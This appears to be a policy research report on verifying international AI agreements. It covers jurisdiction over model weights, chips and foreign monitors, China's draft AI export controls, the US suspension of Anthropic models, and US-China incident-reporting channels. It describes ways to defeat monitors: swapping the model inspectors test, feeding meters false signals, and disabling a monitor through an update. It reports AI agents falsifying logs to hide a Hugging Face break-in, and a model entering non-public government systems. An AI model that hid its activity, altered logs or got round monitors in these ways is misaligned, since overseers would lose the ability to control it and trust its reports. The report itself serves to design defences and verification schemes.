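Each copy of a model's weights is under the authority of the state where it is stored, so copies in five countries are subject to five legal systems. The developer may have a legal claim to all of them, but it can lose control of one without any change to the others. Stealing weights by copying them is normally spying, and arguments about damage are hard to apply to it because the original is unchanged.

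Interference could mean, for example, secretly replacing the copy that inspectors are about to test with a less capable one. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties in checking another country's AI is making sure that inspectors evaluate the correct model. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre under strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. This would tie the model to one location again, but it cannot work once a developer has published the weights.

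In its draft export controls of 16 October 2026, China tries to define when a model leaves a country. The controls would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a model is not a physical item like a gallium ingot, so it is less clear what exporting one means.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that exporters would need a licence for a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the parameter threshold and none above the training threshold.

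The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), considers four ways a company could offer the same restricted model abroad. The export controls would not apply if the company kept the model in China and foreign customers used it through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Giving customers the weights would be an export, even if the company kept the intellectual property. Running the model on the company's own servers abroad would also be an export, although The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that automatic licences might be available. A lightweight version on phones and computers would be exempt.

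The test in all four cases is whether restricted technology leaves China, whoever owns it afterwards. A model's origins can also matter, because the draft would completely ban the export of models trained on what China classifies as "core data", even if the data itself never left the country. A temporary registration rule, in force since 16 October, also covers foreign owners taking control of Chinese technology. ChinaTalk connects this rule with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed despite the move.

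The Commerce Ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and are not aimed at any country. The analyst Lian Jye Su suggests in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the controls could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on technology. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed.

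These rules could hinder verification. A Chinese developer that sent restricted weights to a neutral data centre abroad for testing would be exporting them and would need a licence, which it could not get for a model trained on core data. The governments would have to agree on an exception or put the centre that tests Chinese models in China.

### Remote access to a model

When a person in state B remotely uses a model running in state A, neither the weights nor the chips cross the border. State A has authority over the service, state B has authority over the user and can block the connection, and the provider controls what the user receives. A provider could interfere with verification by secretly sending inspectors' requests to a different model from the one other users get.

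In June 2026 the United States used its authority over an AI service to cut off users around the world. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

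Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique.

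The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day. The commerce secretary wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters, as quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*.

LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that US controls had for years focused on chips and tools rather than foreign access to AI itself. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order limiting access to Anthropic's models the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warns that such an order can also cover API requests that a company's software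 sends on behalf of foreign staff. Under the Chinese draft, by contrast, a foreign customer could use even a restricted model through an API without a licence. American law may move further from the Chinese approach, as the House has passed a Remote Access Security Act, which Kasanmascheff says would let the Commerce Department require licences for some remote use of controlled equipment.

B has no general right to use a model that runs in A. A therefore doesn't violate B's sovereignty, or a pledge against covert interference, by openly suspending access, but the suspension could still stop verification. If a verification body had been using an American model to search satellite images for data centres, an order like the one in June would have halted that work for almost three weeks. An Indian inspector working inside the United States would have lost access too. An agreement that relied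 on remote access would need to license inspectors in advance and require notice before either government withdrew a licence.

### A monitor that belongs to someone else

A meter that A or a verification body installs in B's data centre is on B's territory but is not B's property. B's consent makes the meter's presence lawful. B could interfere with the meter by feeding it a false signal, and the supplier could abuse it by sending an update that turned it into a listening device. The monitoring agreement would have to bind both B and the supplier.

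A pledge not to interfere may also have to bind states other than the one being inspected. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, in Iran, destroyed one of four IAEA cameras and severely damaged another. Iran blamed Israel and suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras. The agency rejected that suggestion, and Iran did not agree to replacements until December. If Iran was right about Israel, a promise between only Iran and the agency would not have protected the cameras.

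The table compares the five objects. It applies existing law to them by inference, since no treaty deals with them together.

| Object | Territorial authority | Ownership and control | Example of interference | Main legal argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | Host state | Operator, which may be foreign | Entering it to break a monitor | Host's sovereignty against other states; the monitoring agreement against the host |
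| Chip and its firmware | State where the chip is | Owner has the chip; designer has the update keys | Firmware that falsifies an agreed location check | Host's sovereignty, strongest if someone must replace the chip |
| Copy of model weights | Each state that has a copy | Developer, and in practice anyone with a copy | Replacing the copy that inspectors will test | The monitoring agreement; sovereignty if another state broke into the host's systems |
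| Remote access | Provider's state over the service; user's state over the user | Provider | Secretly giving inspectors a different model | The monitoring agreement, since there is no general right of access |
| Foreign monitoring device | Host state, within limits it has accepted | Supplying state or verification body; host controls the surroundings | Feeding it false signals | The monitoring agreement and any immunity; host's sovereignty against other states |

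### An update that disables a monitor

Suppose a firm from state A runs a model in a data centre in state B, on chips that a company in state C designed. B has agreed that a monitor attached to the chips will report to a verification body. The firm sends an update from A, and the monitor stops.

The act began in A and took effect in B, so both states can investigate. C can order its company to help, for example by explaining what the update did to the chips, but C is not responsible merely because the chips were designed there. Responsibility otherwise depends on who ordered the update and who knew what it would do.

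If A's government ordered the update, the act is A's. The fact that the data centre in B accepted the update does not count as B's consent, because the staff there agreed to maintenance, not to losing a monitor, and a private company cannot give up B's rights. Governments would still disagree about whether the update violated B's sovereignty, especially if a restart brought the monitor back.

If the firm acted alone, A has not violated anything, though it may have a duty to stop the firm once it finds out. B can use its own law to fine the firm or seize its servers. If B's government knew about the plan and allowed it, B has broken its promise to the other parties and cannot claim that it was itself wronged.

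The update may also have been an honest mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines and hospitals. A monitor that shared a network or an operating system with the monitored firm's servers could fail in the same way.

The parties would do better to regulate updates than to argue afterwards about where the act took place. They could require the firm to announce any change to a system connected to a monitor and test it first on a spare system. B and the verification body would have to approve the change. If the monitor stopped anyway, the chips would have to stop until it worked again. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because a delay of several days could leave the data centre open to attackers. The firm could install those immediately and report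 them within hours, but the parties would have to accept some unexplained gaps in monitoring.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another with immunity granted by the host. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working if an attack disables the servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and the premises are exempt from search and seizure. The two governments wrote a special treaty because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects diplomatic missions, and a server room without diplomats does not clearly qualify as one.

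A monitoring agreement could give meters and recorders the same immunity. It could also copy two duties from the Vienna Convention. First, a host state must protect an embassy from intruders as well as stay out itself, so B would have to guard the meter against thieves and hackers. Second, the host must respect the embassy's premises and archives even after the two states break off relations or go to war. A similar clause would forbid B from opening the recorders if the agreement collapsed.

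The data embassy model suits monitoring less well than backups. Luxembourg has no reason to tamper with Estonia's land register, but a meter measures the host's own chips, so the host has the most to gain from a false reading. It could run a second power cable around the sealed meter without touching it. The host would also worry that the meter contained a hidden transmitter, since its engineers could not open it to check. To address this worry, the two sides could inspect each meter together before sealing it, and grant immunity only to those both had approved. Engineers from both sides would need to be present for any later repair.

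Immunity could also shield the activity that an AI agreement was meant to limit. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments run data centres on Saudi soil under their own laws. If one of these data centres held thousands of AI chips, Saudi Arabia could truthfully tell inspectors that it had no right to let them in. An AI agreement would therefore have to require governments to declare any such sites they control, and forbid hosts from granting immunities that block inspection.

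### Whether software needs a separate rule

Software may be less unusual than much of this suggests. A program always runs on a machine, and some state nearly always has authority over that machine. A ship on the high seas is under the authority of its flag state, and a satellite is under that of the state that registered it. An update that disables a monitor in state B alters a physical device there. On this view, the existing rules about territory are enough, and a special rule for software would only lead to arguments about whether a particular attack counted as software or hardware.

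Harack and colleagues note that AI can be developed and used only on computing hardware, which is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is physical. They also argue that digital verification need not be harder than physical verification, since cryptography already lets computers worldwide check each other's messages on the internet. But their argument is about how to verify an agreement and does not settle who has the right to complain when somebody interferes.

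Software does not need a new theory of sovereignty, as the objection says. But a state cannot exercise authority over a machine it does not know about, and a stolen copy of a model may be on any of millions of machines. A state that relied on a monitor in another country also has no territorial claim if someone interferes with it. Nor does territorial sovereignty settle whether an operator who consents to an update consents to everything the update does. A promise not to stop an agreed monitor or falsify its output, by any means and from any place, would cover both cutting a cable and sending a malicious update, so the parties would not have to decide which of the two was an attack on hardware.

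## Protecting AI incident reports and warning channels

An inspector who doubts a power meter can compare it with a second meter or with the electricity bill. An incident report is harder to check, because its author decides which facts to include, how to describe them and when to send them. Missing reports are also harder to interpret than missing meter readings. Readings stop when a meter breaks, but a month without incident reports may mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody wrote a report, or that somebody blocked one, and a non-interference pledge would forbid only the last of these.

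The Chernobyl disaster shows why protecting incident reports matters. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. That September, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if a nuclear accident may affect them. Even if a government stays silent, foreign instruments can detect radiation that crosses its borders. But an AI model that escapes its developer's control might leave no trace abroad until it does damage there.

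A report can also harm the people who send it, because a useful warning includes details an attacker would want, such as which system failed and how. It might describe a way around a model's safeguards that still works on every copy in use.

### From the developer to a foreign government

If an American developer's AI agents got into a Chinese hospital's network, the first evidence would be in the developer's logs, its automatic records of what the agents did. A spy who read the logs could learn of the flaw and exploit it before anyone fixed it. An intruder could delete them to hide the incident from the developer, or alter them to blame somebody else for the break-in. The developer may also prefer to say little, for fear of losing business. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of business with Fable 5 after the US government learned of a weakness in the model.

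If the developer does report, the national authority will hold its report alongside those of its competitors, which makes the authority an attractive target. In January 2024 hackers broke into a US government system where chemical plants filed their security plans. The agency that ran it found no evidence that files had been copied, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen them. An attacker could also take such a system offline, or send it so many fake reports that staff overlook the real one.

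Companies may distrust the authority that receives their reports. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested a year later that the rule might be helping Chinese state hackers, who were using more previously unknown flaws. The American government also keeps some software flaws secret so that its intelligence services can use them. An AI company that reported a weakness to either government could not rule out that the government would exploit it.

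The authority's government then has to warn Beijing. Officials will probably discuss the warning by email first, and hackers could read it. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the US commerce secretary's email. Someone could also cut the line between the two governments or send a false warning over it. A forged statement can do damage even if its supposed author denies it. In May 2017 hackers posted fake remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler on the state news agency's website. Qatar disowned them, but Saudi Arabia and three other Arab governments broke off relations less than two weeks later, partly because of a long-running quarrel with Qatar.

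A government that receives a genuine warning intact can still abuse it. China could use the flaw that the United States reported to attack other American companies, or cite the admission to justify sanctions. South Africa had a similar experience in November 2021, when it promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. The sender can also abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. None of this is covert interference, because nobody disables or alters a report, so a pledge limited to interference would leave a government free to exploit what its rival had told it.

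### What companies must report at home

A government can only report AI incidents it knows about. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. The act sets no deadline in days for these models, but companies that signed a voluntary code of practice should send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

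California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

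The office can choose to forward a report to the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public-records requests, which protects them from journalists and competitors but not from hackers.

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report a serious break-in to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. In the hospital example, Beijing could hear from the victim two weeks before the developer's deadline in California, and if nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report at all. Washington might then learn of the incident when Beijing angrily asks about it. A warning channel should therefore let the victim state ask about an incident as well as let the other state announce one. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement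 similarly placed the duty to notify on the state that detected interference.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the dialogue had begun and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

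China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue and placed them under the US-China trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could interrupt it. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

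The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts are almost identical, and both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the American text schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text schedules it "in" November. The American text also refers to "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text has "AI".

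The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The difference probably has little practical effect, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the term usually has a narrower meaning, so the channel's rules would need to make clear that incidents with ordinary models count. Neither text includes the condition in Bessent's proposal that an incident must threaten national security. The two governments may have wanted a wider channel, or they may have just kept the announcement short.

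Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Bessent also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the channel should let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Read strictly, this leaves out incidents where nobody yet knows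 whose model is responsible. China's public summary did not list the items on Bessent's agenda.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people close to the Chinese negotiators had more specific aims. They wanted the November talks to define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. The two sides would then agree on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account insists that the arrangement cannot remain verbal. Penalties for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts, and the Trump administration may see them as the kind of governance that Kratsios rejected.

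Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. A Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have published its results by early December.

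The two governments have announced a channel but have not said publicly what counts as an incident, who will answer at each end, how quickly one side must warn the other, or what companies must tell their governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. The September texts on AI also do not mention interference with the channel, or with the agencies and companies that would supply its information.

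### Whether anyone would use it

Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government alerts the other. Paul Triolo expects unauthorised access by an AI agent to be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, governments would learn of accidents earlier but might receive many minor alerts, which officials would learn to ignore. They would receive few alerts under Chan's, but some would come only after the victim had begun to suspect an attack.

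Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Sisson adds that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affects the control of nuclear weapons. But the victim of a break-in may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, so the rules for sending a warning should not depend on the distinction.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is fairly optimistic about the channel because Sun thinks the two governments need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, even if they don't yet trust each other. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable but questions whether the two governments would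 use it effectively. Harjani expects it to do little to slow the competition between their companies, and The Straits Times points out that the plan gives those companies no role.

The record of other lines between Washington and Beijing supports Harjani's doubt. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, even though the line worked. A promise not to interfere would not have helped, because refusing or ignoring a call is not interference. The parties would need a separate duty to acknowledge each message within a fixed time.

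Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may already be close to the most current relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content at first with a conversation about how each country sees the risks. On that view, a pledge of non-interference may be too ambitious for now. But it would require less of the two governments than a shared definition of an incident, because neither would have to disclose anything.

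Triolo expects the channel to remain useful when tensions rise, as long as both sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. This would be safer, but a warning that omits how an agent got in may not be enough for the victim to stop it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents reportedly falsified logs to hide their activity during a break-in at Hugging Face. The incident did not become a diplomatic crisis, because both companies are American. A month earlier, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and Australia is an American ally.

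If the 700 agents had entered a Chinese platform instead, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, traceable, if at all, to an American company. They would also have found falsified logs, which investigators usually take as evidence that a person wanted to hide something. A hidden, well-coordinated intrusion from abroad looks like the work of an intelligence service. If the platform also stored incident reports or monitoring data, China might conclude that the United States had broken a non-interference pledge, even though no American official had ordered the intrusion.

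Washington would then have to persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A message over the channel would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. It would be more convincing if the developer stopped the agents at once and the intrusion ended, or if the United States told the platform's staff where to find any agents they had missed. A state that was spying would be reluctant to give up its access this way.

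Falsified logs can also lead an honest government to pass on false information. Suppose Washington, relying on the developer's logs, told Beijing that the agents had copied nothing, and Chinese investigators later found copies. Beijing might reasonably think Washington had lied. A first report should therefore separate what investigators have confirmed from what they have only read in logs that the agents could have changed. Developers could also send a second copy of each log to a system the agents cannot reach.

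### The UN norm on emergency response teams

The closest existing promise to a pledge on incident reporting covers computer emergency response teams. These teams share warnings with their counterparts abroad and help organisations contain cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts proposed eleven voluntary norms for states, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Under norm (k), a state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or knowingly support others who do so. It also should not use its own teams for malicious international activity.

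An incident response team can ask for protection, much as an ambulance crew can, because it helps victims and does not fight. If governments used such teams as cover for hacking, other countries would stop sharing warnings with them and might treat them as targets.

Interface counts norm (k) among the existing norms that are easiest to apply to real operations, though it finds the norms as a whole too ambiguous to guide the people who carry out those operations. Part of the ambiguity is in the word "harm". Deleting an incident report from a team's server or taking the server offline would harm the team's systems. On a reasonable reading, altering the report would too. Copying the report probably would not, and neither would forging a message in the team's name from another computer, because that leaves the team's systems untouched.

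The word "authorised" matters more for AI because many of the bodies that would handle AI incidents are not emergency response teams. The table applies the norm's wording to them by inference.

| Who holds or sends the report | Whether norm (k) protects their systems | Why |
|---|---|---|
| National computer emergency response team | Yes | The norm covers its systems whether a person or an AI agent caused the incident |
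| Government institute that tests AI models | Only if its government also authorises it to respond to incidents | Testing models is not emergency response |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Doubtful | It handles emergencies, but mostly not as a computer response team |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful | It is a regulator, and it belongs to the EU rather than to a single state |
| AI developer's own security team | Probably not | It normally works for the company without government authorisation |
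| Officials at either end of the US-China channel | No, unless they belong to an authorised team | Passing on warnings is diplomacy |

Governments could close much of this gap without negotiating a new norm. Each could publicly name its AI incident body as an authorised emergency response team and promise that it will take no part in offensive operations. That promise would be awkward for a body inside an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, handles major cyber incidents but belongs to GCHQ, which also spies and conducts cyberattacks. A rival might doubt that such an agency keeps the two sides' files separate. A separate civilian body would be easier to trust, but it might know less about attacks by foreign states.

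Even then, the norm would remain a political commitment, and it would still not cover forged messages.

### Securing the line and limiting what a report reveals

Engineering can reduce the need for promises not to interfere. When the United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, they used teleprinters connected by cable, with a radio link as backup. Each side encoded its messages with tapes of random characters that it had made itself and delivered through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret encryption methods. Operators sent test messages every hour so they would soon notice if the line failed. Accidents did cut the cable, but operators could still send messages by radio.

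An AI channel could use modern versions of the same methods. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody changed it on the way. If the sender also numbers the messages, a gap in the numbers reveals a missing one. These measures would make blocking and forgery easier to detect, but they cannot show that a report is true, and they would not expose an intruder who stole the key or altered the report before an official signed it.

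The two governments could limit exploitation by sending reports in stages. They might first disclose only that an incident was under way, which systems it seemed to affect, and how the other side should protect itself. A technical account could follow once engineers had fixed the flaw. Software researchers already work this way, usually giving a company about 90 days to repair its product before they publish. Delay would be dangerous if agents were already using the flaw against the other country, so there would have to be an exception giving that country the details immediately.

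A pledge could then cover what these measures leave exposed. Each government would promise not to block, alter or forge messages on the channel, impersonate its staff, or tamper with the systems of the bodies that each side lists as its sources. Some of those bodies might be private companies. Each government could also promise not to use a reported flaw to attack the state that reported it. Neither could easily check that last promise, since the other's hackers might have found the same flaw on their own, so companies would still have good reason to fix a flaw before describing it in detail.

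## Bilateral and multilateral cyber pledges and how they fared

Governments made several promises about hacking in 2015. Russia and China signed an agreement in May, a UN group of government experts finished a list of eleven norms that summer, and in September the United States and China promised not to steal each other's business secrets. None of these promises provided for inspectors, so most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from security companies, prosecutors and leaks.

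### The promise between Obama and Xi

President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their pledge in Washington on 25 September 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and confidential business data, if the aim was to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) state the promise in the same words. It was a political commitment that covered only theft meant to help businesses, so either government could still hack a company to learn about weapons without breaking the pledge.

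The two governments also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, where each could complain if the other was slow to help respond to a cyberattack, and to set up a hotline for urgent cases. They held the dialogue three times by the end of 2016 and once more, under a new name, in October 2017, after which it lapsed.

Nine months after the pledge, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which counted 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for its interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries. The report's monthly chart runs from February 2013 to May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports a fall from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

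According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge. But break-ins had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. They dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought this might have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye preferred other explanations. Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security researchers had also begun to expose Chinese hacking in detail, notably in a February 2013 report that traced years of corporate theft to one army unit. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. The indictment's timing best matches the start of the decline, but Xi's reforms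 were under way at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

FireEye's count also included break-ins at public bodies and spying for military purposes, which the pledge did not forbid. Stolen navigation technology, for example, could help either a company or a navy, and FireEye conceded that it could not tell which without seeing how the thief used it. FireEye could also see only part of the internet, mainly its customers' networks, so if hackers had got better at hiding, it would have looked as though they had stopped. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge, compared with the 60 to 70 that FireEye had tracked in 2013.

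By late 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its 2015 commitment. That November USTR (2018), the office of the US trade representative, reported that China had not fundamentally changed its practices on technology and intellectual property. A month later prosecutors charged two men with hacking for the group APT10, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The men had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used them to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this violated the commitment. China denied the accusation, and no court had tested the charges. In 2024 another USTR review found that China had become "more aggressive", particularly through cyber intrusions.

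Rosenstein inferred a commercial purpose partly because many of the victims were in industries that China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had marked for growth. This is reasonable evidence, but some of those industries, such as aerospace, also have military value.

The cyber policy specialist James Lewis writes in *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the pledge failed much sooner. In his account, it collapsed after a few months, when Chinese hackers returned to commercial theft and the United States did not object. FireEye's low figures for spring 2016 fit poorly with that timing. Lewis' explanation for the failure is more convincing. He writes that both governments believed national security justified some spying on companies, but China thought it also justified stealing purely commercial technology to build up its industry. Beijing also could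 not, or would not, control private hackers.

A pledge on AI monitoring could avoid that dispute by banning acts regardless of motive. A government that disabled a meter the parties had agreed on would break the pledge whether it wanted to hide a training run or help a company.

### Russia and China

On 8 May 2015, Russia and China signed a cyber agreement that some commentators called a "nonaggression pact" for cyberspace. Korzak (2015), in *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?*, quotes Article 4, which gives each side a right to protect its information resources against "misuse and unsanctioned interference", including computer attacks, and forbids each side to commit such acts against the other. The agreement was a treaty rather than a political commitment, and it provided for two consultations a year and permanent points of contact. But Korzak found the key terms so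 vague that each side could interpret them differently, and doubted that the two governments would take the promise seriously.

Reports of hacking between the two countries began almost at once. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers had used Chinese-language tools against Russian telecoms and military targets from July to September 2015, according to the University of Washington. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) about a flurry of spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms by groups whose tools relied on Chinese characters. One of these groups appeared to have switched from American energy companies to diplomats in Russia and its neighbours. If other groups did the same, part of the fall in break-ins at American organisations came from hackers changing targets.

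Russian hackers may have been active in China too. Laskai and Grigsby report in *A Fancy Bear Finds Its Way Into the Middle Kingdom* that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 found activity there by APT28, a group the US government links to Russian intelligence.

The most detailed evidence comes from the years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Record's *Researchers report rare intrusion by suspected Chinese hackers into Russian tech firm* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that China had repeatedly hacked Russian agencies and defence companies to steal military intelligence. The investigation drew on outside analysts and a leaked document from the FSB, Russia's security service. The document calls China an "enemy" and describes a secret programme to counter its spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2025). Meanwhile, Russia's defence minister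 publicly said relations with China were better than ever. A treaty with regular consultations evidently does not guarantee that a victim will complain openly.

This evidence does not prove a breach. The use of Chinese-language tools does not show that a government was responsible. The reported cases also all seem to be espionage, which Article 4 forbids only if "unsanctioned interference" includes spying. The reports do not describe either country disabling or falsifying the other's systems, the acts that matter most for AI monitoring. But the two countries are partners with little reason to sabotage each other, so the treaty may deserve little credit for the absence of such reports.

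### Eleven norms for every state

The UN norms took much longer to negotiate. Russia proposed a binding cyber treaty in 1998 but could not win enough support. The UN then set up small groups of government experts, which met in private and decided by consensus. The first, in 2004, failed because of American opposition. In 2015 a group of twenty experts agreed on the eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly recommended to all states. Besides protecting emergency response teams, the norms ask states not to damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and to respond when a state under attack asks for help.

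The norm on infrastructure covers only state activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". This wording weakens the norm, because governments that disagree about the law can also disagree about what the norm forbids.

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed the norms, but the next group of UN experts broke up in 2017 without a report. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group's 25 members disagreed over self-defence and countermeasures. Cuba and Russia especially opposed the idea that a state could respond to a cyberattack by non-cyber means. The United States then sponsored another expert group, while Russia sponsored a separate body open to all UN members. Both bodies reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

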